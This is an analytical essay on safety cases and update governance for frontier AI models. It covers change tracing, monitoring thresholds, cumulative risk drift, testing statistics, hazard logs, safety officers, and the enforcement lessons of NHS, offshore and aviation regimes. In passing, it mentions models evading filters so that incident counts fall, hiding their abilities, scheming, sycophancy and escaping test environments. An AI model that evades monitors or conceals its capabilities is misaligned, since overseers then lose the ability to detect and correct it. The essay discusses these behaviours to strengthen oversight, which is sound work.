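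Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme on a real system. It also has a weakness for frontier AI, because it relies on someone labelling each change as a patch, minor or major. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to have a subtle effect, and Cao and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with 1,600 ordinary training examples. A developer could sincerely have called either change minor. It would be safer to treat every change to model weights as major until tests show otherwise.

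Almost all the evidence about a model's behaviour depends on its weights. Engineers can replace an aircraft's radio without reassessing the evidence about its wings, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that produces its refusals and guarantee that training left it unchanged. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some component updates need only a local check while others can invalidate several claims at once, and that engineers still lack principled rules for handling this.

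Tracing is therefore most useful for changes outside the model. If a company adds a tool, loosens a filter or admits new users, it can use a good register to quickly find the claims that the change could affect. The company also has a reason to rely on controls outside the model where it can, because a limit enforced by a payment server is much easier to recheck after an update than a model's tendency to stay within the same limit.

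### Watching the system in use

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer has to show that:

- it made the update under a formal procedure that lets it restore the old version;
- the new version is no worse than the old one, or than another reference system, on safety tests;
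- live safety indicators are within limits that it set in advance;
- somebody approved the revised safety case, and the records show which version the evidence concerns.

A live indicator might be the number of times a week that a filter stops an agent from sending out private data. Suppose the average is 20 and the incidents occur independently. If the company investigates any week with more than 35, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 24 years. But if an update doubles the true rate to 40, the company has only a 76% chance of noticing in the first week. Lowering the limit to 30 raises that chance to about 94%, but false alarms will then occur about once every year and a half.

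Setting the limit before the update prevents the company from deciding afterwards that 38 incidents is normal. But the count includes only incidents the filter catches. If the new model gets around the filter, the count may fall while the danger rises. Srivastava would treat the absence of recorded incidents on an unmonitored route as inconclusive.

Live indicators also detect problems only after the release. A company may be able to tolerate a few bad payments from a refund agent before it finds the fault. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to watch for earlier signs, such as suspicious requests that nearly got through.

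### Why comparison needs a fixed baseline

Comparing a new version with the old one is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know exactly how safe either is. An example from Lee and colleagues requires "no statistically significant degradation", but with few tests, even a large deterioration can fail to reach statistical significance. In the ambient scribe example earlier, the rise in invented medicines wasn't statistically significant, yet the new model had a real fault. A better rule requires enough evidence to rule out any deterioration larger than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use this stricter rule in another of their patterns.

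Even the stricter rule can fail when updates are frequent. Suppose it allows any update that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the version it replaces. Twelve monthly updates that each add 5% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by about 80% in a year (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80).

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for small losses in effectiveness that add up over successive trials. *A victim of its own progress* describes how this happens in migraine treatment. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and the next shows that drug C is not much worse than drug B. The total loss can go undetected because nobody compares drug C with the original evidence that drug A worked.

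Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated several rules for approving updates automatically and found that accuracy regularly deteriorated under simple rules that didn't limit the overall rate of mistaken approvals. Rules that did limit it controlled the deterioration and still approved most real improvements.

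The obvious remedy is to compare every version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. If the company also capped the total increase in risk at 20%, it would stop the fourth 5% update, which would bring the total to about 22%. A fixed baseline also makes the increase easier to detect, because small increases add up to a larger one. If a model fails 1% of the time, the company would need about half a million trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.05%, using a conventional test with a 5% false alarm rate. It would need about 2,700 trials of each to detect the accumulated rise to 1.8%.

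The company needs to compare each update with both the original baseline and the previous version. If one update halves the risk and the next doubles it, the risk returns to its original level, and a comparison with the baseline alone would not show that the second update increased the risk.

The company also has to test the baseline under current conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods of controlling errors work only if the data keep coming from the same source in the same way. A score from last January is weak evidence of how well the old model would resist this December's jailbreaks, so the company should run both models on the new attacks. This requires access to the old model, which a business that rents its model may lose if the supplier withdraws it.

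### When repeated testing lets a bad version through

Frequent updates also make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and a developer proposes twelve, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Reusing the same test questions makes the problem worse, because developers learn from each result and gradually tailor the system to the test.

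In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) propose a release test for AI systems that analyse data. Such a system makes a false positive if, for example, it declares two drugs equivalent when they aren't. Before each release, a validator runs the proposed version and a fixed reference version on newly simulated data in which the correct answer is always "no". The validator approves the release only if it can show, with enough confidence, that the false positive rate is below a limit.

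The developer starts with a risk budget, such as a 0.5% chance of ever releasing a bad version. Each update gets a smaller share of that budget than the last, so the required confidence rises with every update. The first update can use about 61% of the budget available for updates, and the second and third can use a quarter and a ninth as much as the first. The total never exceeds the budget, however many updates follow, and the number of simulations needed grows only slowly.

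Sun and colleagues tried this on two systems, one that judged whether drugs were equivalent and one that decided whether to launch product features. In every run, another AI model proposed ten updates to each system. The target was a false positive rate of at most 5%. The rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation, but stayed below 5% with it. The validated systems were still 82% and 96% as able to detect real effects as they would have been with an ideal choice of updates.

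This is strong evidence that a lifetime budget can work when developers can simulate the problem and know the right answer, as they can for drug trials. For an agent with access to somebody's email, they can simulate known attacks, but the guarantee wouldn't cover an attack that nobody had thought to include.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure?

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when n times p is about 3. So a developer that sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

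Cao and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model 288 harmful requests. A model that refused all of them might still comply with about 1% of similar requests. In Srivastava's refund example, 25 failed attempts to get an oversized payment aren't enough to show that fewer than 10% would succeed, but 60 are. (Srivastava uses a slightly stricter calculation, which gives an upper limit of 6% for 60 tests instead of 5%.)

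To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim. If the developer updates the model every week and can't reuse old results, it will need more than 1.5 million tests a year for this one claim.

The tests also have to be relevant and independent. A developer might produce 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 basic requests a hundred times each. If the model treats every rewording alike, the developer has done only 300 tests and can rule out only failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) investigates whether assuming independence makes such claims too optimistic. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. Once they find one that works, they will use it again, so the failure rate on ordinary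 requests is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

Testing alone can't establish the most ambitious safety targets. Buhl and colleagues gave the example of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. To demonstrate that from operating experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe, added up across all the identical systems it runs. A safety case with such a target has to rely mostly on other evidence, such as limits on what the model can access.

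### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

A developer could avoid some retesting by proving in advance that an update can't break a given property. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this by keeping each of a model's weights between an upper and a lower limit. They then calculate the worst result that any weights within those limits could produce on a set of test examples. If that result meets the requirement, so does every model within the limits. An optimisation procedure makes the allowed region as large as it can, so that the model can still learn new things.

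The safe region also solves the problem of gradual deterioration for the property it protects. Its limits stay fixed across updates, so the hundredth update has to meet the same requirement as the first.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The original model already meets the requirement.
- The requirement concerns an average over many inputs, such as accuracy, and the measure has fixed upper and lower bounds.
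- The test examples are independent and come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive.

An average can hide rare but disastrous failures. Under the formula Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, testing 10,000 examples gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is precise enough for a claim that a classifier is at least 90% accurate. Reducing the margin to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million examples, far more than the 30,000 failure-free tests in the simpler calculation.

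The experiments were also small. For handwritten digits, the researchers used a three-layer network. For photographs, they started with a larger network but updated only its last layer. For hate speech and the sentiment of online posts, they trained one simple layer on the numerical summaries of text that existing language models produce, without changing those models. They never certified changes to the weights inside a large language model.

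In principle the method works for a model of any size, but the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper. The safe region for the early layers can then shrink until the developer can hardly change them. A company might use the method now for a small filter alongside a frontier model. To use it on the frontier model itself, somebody would first have to express a property such as "doesn't help with cyberattacks" as a score on a representative set of examples. The proof would also no longer hold if the company gave the model a new tool, because it covers only changes to the weights.

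### Could a regulator approve a range of changes in advance?

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get changes approved in advance through predetermined change control plans, and this approach could work for some changes to general-purpose models. It looks most promising where something outside the model limits what an update can do. Sun and colleagues prove a result for one such case, an AI analyst that can choose only among a fixed set of procedures, each of which runs ordinary code. The developer can test the worst case, in which the system reports a positive result whenever any of the procedures would. If the false positive rate is acceptable even then, the developer can replace the language model without new simulations, as long as the procedures stay the same.

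Without limits on the procedures, the choice of model can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching a data analysis agent from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its false positive rate from 8% to 78%. A regulator that had approved "routine model replacements" without such limits would also have approved this switch.

Agents that act in the world need a broader kind of limit. Srivastava suggests defining which tools an agent may use, which actions need a person's approval, what it may remember and how far it may delegate work. Actions fall into four classes, ranging from those with no outside effect to irreversible ones. A regulator could approve future updates to a refund agent on condition that the payment server still enforced the refund limit, the agent gained no new tools, and each version passed fresh tests against a fixed baseline. Updates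 that only removed permissions would be even easier to approve, though someone should check that they didn't also remove a way for the agent to report problems.

The same approach is much less convincing for a new frontier model offered to the public. The statistical methods depend on developers knowing what to measure. Feng and colleagues studied devices with a single intended use, a stable group of patients and agreed measures of accuracy, none of which a general-purpose chatbot has. A plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025 could have set strict limits on every test OpenAI then used for release decisions and still have allowed the release of the sycophantic update.

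Larger capability gains are harder to approve in advance because the developer doesn't yet know what the new model will be able to do. The developer could promise to stop if the model exceeded a threshold, but that would only identify the models a pre-approved plan doesn't cover. Such a plan might reasonably cover a year of small fine-tunes on the developer's own servers, with tests for refusals and broader misbehaviour, a cap on total deterioration and a ban on new tools. If an incident revealed a kind of failure that those tests didn't measure, the regulator would have to suspend the plan until the developer added a test for it.

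## Would the health IT model work for frontier AI?

Parts of the health IT model would probably work for frontier AI developers, but it would be much harder to apply at the businesses that use their AI. No published work appears to propose transferring the whole model, so the comparison below is original and untested. The closest precedent is a short passage in which Feakins and colleagues suggest hazard logs for frontier AI. They think developers are well placed to keep these logs because they already test for dangerous capabilities and publish system cards.

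### A hazard log for each version

A system card describes a model at the time of its release. A hazard log would carry each hazard forward from one release to the next, so that staff could see which control they were relying on and when they last tested it. This invented example follows one hazard of an email agent, that a malicious message could trick it into sending private documents to an attacker:

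| Version | What changed | What the log would record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release; the agent drafts messages and the user sends them | Users in a trial noticed the suspicious drafts | Closed |
| 1.1 | The agent can send messages itself | The trial no longer applies; the developer must test attacks on the agent | Open |
| 1.2 | A filter blocks attachments to unknown addresses | The filter passed its tests, but each business must supply its own list of known addresses | Transferred |
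| 1.3 | A new model replaces the old one | The filter's tests need a check; the tests of the model's own resistance need repeating | Open |

The statuses are the ones the Birmingham trust uses, so "transferred" means that the business still has work to do.

Developers would have to define a version more broadly than a hospital supplier does, including the system prompt, tools, memory and safeguards as well as the model. They would also need a different way to score risk. A catastrophic hazard never scores below 3 on the NHS matrix, so a developer could make an already unlikely disaster a hundred times less likely without changing its score. Feakins and colleagues raise the related problem that if a model could cause human extinction, the severity seems infinite and even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as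 reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company would still have to estimate that benefit.

A more basic problem is that nobody can list all the hazards of a general-purpose model in advance. A hospital team can walk through the steps of prescribing a drug and ask what might go wrong at each. A general-purpose model has no such sequence, because people use it for tasks as different as preparing tax returns, coping with bereavement and writing malware. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on categories they had already chosen,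 such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But some hazards don't fit any obvious category. For example, before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, a hazard workshop probably wouldn't have predicted that training a model on insecure code could make it recommend enslaving humans.

Developers can make the task easier by listing what a system can affect instead of everything people might ask it to do. A refund agent, for example, can pay money, read customer records and send messages. A team can work out the harm from a wrong payment without predicting why the model might make one. For an agent with a few tools, this should produce a fairly complete list of harms, though not of causes.

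The health IT model works badly for a public chatbot, which can do harm just by giving bad advice. A developer would need testers told to look for anything strange, and a place in the hazard log for observations that don't match an existing hazard. OpenAI's testers could have used such an entry in April 2025 to record that GPT-4o felt "off" to them. Even then, closing every hazard in the log would not show that the model was safe, because the log would cover only the hazards somebody had thought of.

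### An officer who approves the log

The health IT model also makes a named person responsible for approving each version of the log. Few AI companies publicly describe a comparable role. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The researchers scored what companies had written down, so a company may have a risk officer it doesn't mention, or may document one who does little in practice.

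Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy, as GovAI notes. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, so in this respect the officer has more formal power than a CSO, who advises the managers who decide. But the CSO has two advantages. CSOs are registered professionals, so a doctor or nurse who signs a document they know to be false may have to answer to a professional regulator as well as an employer, and AI safety staff have no equivalent body. The hospital also has its own CSO, who doesn't work for the manufacturer and can question its report.

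An AI company could easily appoint an officer, but making that officer independent would be harder. The officer's salary, shares and future career may depend on a company that wants to release its next model. The officer also has to understand how training changes a model's behaviour, and most people with that knowledge work for AI companies or hope to.

A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the problem. On October 2, 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation. Some of the information in question had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals a week later as a response to a "breach of trust". The company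 said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disagree. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about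 safety.

Chan's account doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly which material the researchers allegedly mishandled. The company has a legitimate reason to control such material, since careless disclosure about a model's cyber abilities could help attackers. But it also decided what was sensitive, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. None of the three researchers is described as an officer with the power to approve releases, so the dispute doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an officer who refused to sign.

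A developer that wanted a credible officer could agree in writing beforehand what the officer may share with outside evaluators, and could require a board committee to approve the officer's dismissal. Requiring approval would make a bad officer harder to remove, but it would also give a good one some protection from a chief executive who wants to move quickly. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California and EU law already include protections for whistleblowers. Those protections are probably more useful to somebody who reports a danger than to an officer whose employer objects to how they handled routine contact with an evaluator.

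### Separate cases for the developer and the deployer

Most work on frontier AI safety cases concerns the developer. Buhl and colleagues explicitly leave out businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Under the health IT model, each of those businesses would also have to examine its own setting, which could reveal hazards that the developer can't see, such as staff who approve every request without reading it.

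*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a way to connect the two arguments. While designing a system, engineers mark the points where their safety argument depends on how people will operate it. The operators then need to supply arguments only for those points. For instance, the developer of a refund agent might assume a person reviews every payment above $100. A shop that uses the agent would need to show who reviews the payments, how many that person handles and what happens when the reviewer is on holiday. If the shop later raises the limit to $1,000, it can see at once which part of the developer's argument it has undermined.

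For the health IT model to work for frontier AI, developers would have to give customers much more information than they do now. A hospital can read the manufacturer's full safety case report, but an AI developer has reasons to withhold the details of its safeguards, which could help attackers or competitors. The developer could instead publish the list of operating conditions and let an independent evaluator check the confidential argument behind them.

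The larger obstacle is the number of deployers. One model may have thousands of business customers, and most have no safety staff. A two-person company that adds a chatbot to its website won't hold a hazard workshop every time the model changes. English hospitals employ clinicians and have legal duties to patients, yet they still lack both reports for most of their systems, so it is unrealistic to expect small software firms to do better.

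A sensible version would demand less from most businesses. A business that used a model only to summarise its own documents could accept the developer's standard conditions. One that let the model move money, advise patients or control equipment would have to write its own safety case. According to BMJ Group, the follow-up study of NHS compliance reaches a similar conclusion for hospitals and recommends "centralised assessment with local risk management". The weakness is that businesses would have to categorise themselves correctly, and a harmless document tool can gradually turn into one that makes decisions.

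### Checking other companies' components

DCB0129 requires manufacturers to assess the third-party components in their products. Applied to AI, this would make a company that sells an agent responsible for assessing the underlying model, the web services the agent calls and any third-party filter it relies on. Currently, each company can assume that its suppliers have done the safety work, and this requirement would close that gap.

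The duty would be hard to meet unless developers changed how they supply models. At a minimum, a developer would need to identify each version, keep it available unchanged for a stated period and warn customers before withdrawing it. It should also say whether it thinks a new version has changed any risk, since hospitals found that they couldn't learn this from a list of new features alone. Customers could then run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

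Even with good notices, the customer could examine the model only from the outside. The same is true of many software components, but a model performs most of the product's functions and can fail in ways unrelated to the customer's task. A firm that tests a model on 500 customer enquiries will learn a lot about how it handles enquiries, but it will have to rely on the developer's evidence about whether the model would exploit a flaw in the firm's network. Assessing components would therefore help most with ordinary failures in the customer's product, and less with the severe risks that frontier safety cases are mainly about.

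### Testing incidents against the safety case

Requirement 7.2.2 calls for an assessment of whether an incident has weakened the safety case. The EU's Code of Practice already contains much of what AI developers would need to do the same. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must monitor media reports, research and incident databases, and give downstream developers and users a clear way to report problems. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and then send updates every four weeks until it is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Their reports must cover the root cause and the model's involvement.

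The health IT model would extend this practice to less serious events and to developers outside the Code. Each incident record would name the affected version and the related hazard log entry, and the officer would decide which safety case claims were still valid. Developers would also need a way to share what they learned from incidents with each other.

For the most severe harms, however, waiting for incidents will not work. Suppose one industry's AI systems would cause a catastrophe once every 20 years on average, and another's once every 100 years. The first would have a 61% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, and the second a 90% chance, so a decade without one would be weak evidence of which industry is safer. Even at the higher rate, a model used for only four months would have a 98% chance of being retired before a catastrophe occurred.

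Stelling and colleagues give further reasons why AI companies can't rely on learning gradually from accidents, which helped older industries improve. Some harms could be irreversible, capabilities may advance faster than safeguards, and a model might hide its abilities or evade the controls on it. Competition may also push companies to move ahead before they have learned from earlier accidents.

Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because they are more common. If one control failure in 200 led to a catastrophe, an industry with one catastrophe every 20 years would have about ten control failures a year. Developers could learn from those failures without waiting for a catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face was a near miss of this kind.

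Near misses are useful only if someone notices them, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own. A near miss also provides evidence only about harms that follow the same route. A developer could learn a great deal about its isolation from ten escapes from test environments, but nothing about whether a terrorist could get help with a pathogen. And if a model were deliberately hiding its aims, its record might look clean because it was avoiding detection. Incident reviews are therefore worth copying, but the safety case for the rarest harms has to rest on tests, limits on access and deliberate attempts to break the controls.

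### Would anyone have time to do it?

At English trusts' staffing levels, safety officers have about 2.7 days a year for each system. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from two slightly different sets of organisations and assumes that officers divide their time equally among systems, which they shouldn't.

At 7.5 hours a day, 2.7 days is about 20 hours. That would give the officer an hour and 40 minutes per change if a system changed once a month, or 23 minutes if its model, prompt, tools or safeguards changed every week. AI companies can move at that pace. Within one month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and decided against releasing its successor. In 2025, it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, diagnosed the problem and began withdrawing it in under a week.

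A serious review takes far longer. The six outside experts who examined Google DeepMind's scheming case spent about 78 working days on it in total. At the NHS rate, that equals 29 years of review time for one system. Most updates wouldn't need such a thorough review, but a few would.

Large AI developers could afford the necessary staff. If a company had ten products that each changed once a week, and checking each change against the log took half a day, the checks would take 260 days of work a year. Four major releases a year, each with a 78-day review, would add 312 days. The total is 572 days, or fewer than three full-time people. The company would want several times that number to cover holidays, disagreements and emergencies, but the cost would still be trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

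The same calculation looks much worse for deployers. If 10,000 businesses each spent half a day checking a monthly model update, the work would take the equivalent of about 270 full-time safety staff. Each business would contribute only six days a year, which is too little to justify hiring an expert but too much to expect of someone with no training. Businesses would also repeat much of each other's work, which strengthens the argument for making the developer or a shared assessor do the common part once.

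### Do safety cases improve safety or just produce paper?

Some critics would object to the whole exercise because they think safety cases are a poor way to manage risk. Their best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after refuelling in mid-air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger.

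Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the RAF's suppliers had written the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. In his 2009 review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

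An accurate hazard log would have shown many open risks, but preventing this also required somebody to refuse to sign. The DCB standards address one of the failings by requiring the officer to be a clinician who understands how people use the software. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to involve the staff who supervise it every day, as well as the researchers who built it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a broader criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), which she summarised on an engineers' mailing list in Leveson (2014), *NYTimes*. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers are prone to the same confirmation bias. Regulators would also need to be experts in every kind of argument a company might offer. She adds that civil aviation,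 which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules.

Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown an unbiased safety case to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry. He thinks that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' judgement and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

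Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and they think frontier AI developers have neglected this. They also reject the suggestion that an organisation's culture matters only for weaker systems, arguing that a careful organisation matters even more when a model is more capable and less transparent.

Other defenders also think the answer is better safety cases. Haddon-Cave calls them "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with help from operators, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. Hawkins proposes that after each step of the argument, the team look for reasons it might be wrong and address them before continuing.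 Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the team keeps monitoring and updating it after the system goes into use.

These remedies are sensible, but they conflict. The people who know a system best should write its safety case, yet they are also the people most likely to believe in it, so an outside challenger is essential. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator who helped develop such regimes, argues that mature industries counter confirmation bias through rigorous challenge from the regulator. An engineer writing in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* says that assessors who work with safety cases approach their job no differently from those in civil aviation, and sees no systematic bias. That is one person's impression, but following a rulebook doesn't make anyone immune to wishful thinking.

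Neither side has strong evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who specialize in the subject, concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

Detailed technical rules are not yet a convincing alternative for frontier AI. Wilkinson notes that such rules suit the US nuclear submarine fleet, which Leveson had cited as a model, because one organisation runs a small number of similar vessels. Offshore installations vary much more. AI systems also vary, and Buhl and colleagues argue that experts have little confidence about which specific measures would make the most capable ones safe. Rules could also become obsolete soon after a government adopted them.

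Safety cases can be combined with fixed rules. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform recommended both. DCB0129 is also a mixture, because it requires analysis of every modification but doesn't prescribe how to make software safe. Leveson's objections apply much more strongly to the free-form argument than to that requirement. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* criticises "paperwork culture", but it also lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change as a safety problem. Even a developer that doubts the value of safety cases has good reason to adopt a rule that no change to a model goes live until somebody has checked what it affects.

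### Is the design at fault, or the lack of enforcement?

Low compliance in the NHS could mean that the standards are unrealistic, or just that nobody enforces them. In offshore oil, by comparison, a regulator must approve a company's safety case before the company can operate. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs when Leveson described the system in 2014. Norway had roughly 100 staff doing audit and compliance work for 105 installations. The United States, which didn't use safety cases, had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58.

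A missing safety case would be hard to overlook under the British system. This suggests that the many missing documents in the NHS have much to do with enforcement, since English hospitals can deploy software without any outside body checking that the documents exist. BMJ Group reports that the NHS researchers want the Care Quality Commission to do this checking, and want compliance to count in the framework NHS England uses to oversee trusts.

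Enforcement wouldn't solve everything, because a part-time officer would still have only 2.7 days to write and maintain each report an inspector demanded. Under pressure, trusts might copy templates, which would improve the compliance figures without making patients safer. The design is partly at fault, even if nobody has enforced it, because it requires far more work than organisations have staff to do.

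Inspection can also become superficial. Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors of railway safety cases tended to check paperwork instead of what happened in practice. According to a former railway inspector whose evidence Haddon-Cave quotes, they seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The railways had safety cases and audits, so they avoided the NHS's most obvious failure, but a poor safety case could still pass an audit.

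There is some evidence that inspected safety cases do good. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The findings are more about perceptions and practices than about accidents.

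The accident data don't settle whether safety cases make industries safer. Leveson asserts that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that Leveson gives no source and that published North Sea figures don't support the claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they can't show whether accidents fell at that point. Major disasters are also too rare for a simple comparison.

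Frontier AI would be easier to inspect than the NHS in one important way, because it has few developers. A regulator with 100 specialists, like Norway's, could assign about eight to each of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed. At the offshore ratio of one inspector per installation, the NHS would need almost 15,000 inspectors for its known deployments. Inspecting every business that uses an AI model would be even less practical, so a regulator would have to concentrate on developers and a few high-risk deployers.

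Finding the specialists could be harder than paying for them. Leveson describes meeting a European regulator who relied on companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer. A regulator of frontier AI would start in a worse position, because even the developers can't fully explain how their models work. METR's reviews show that capable outsiders can still find serious gaps in a developer's argument, but those reviews relied on access that the developer had chosen to give. An inspector would need a legal right to that access.
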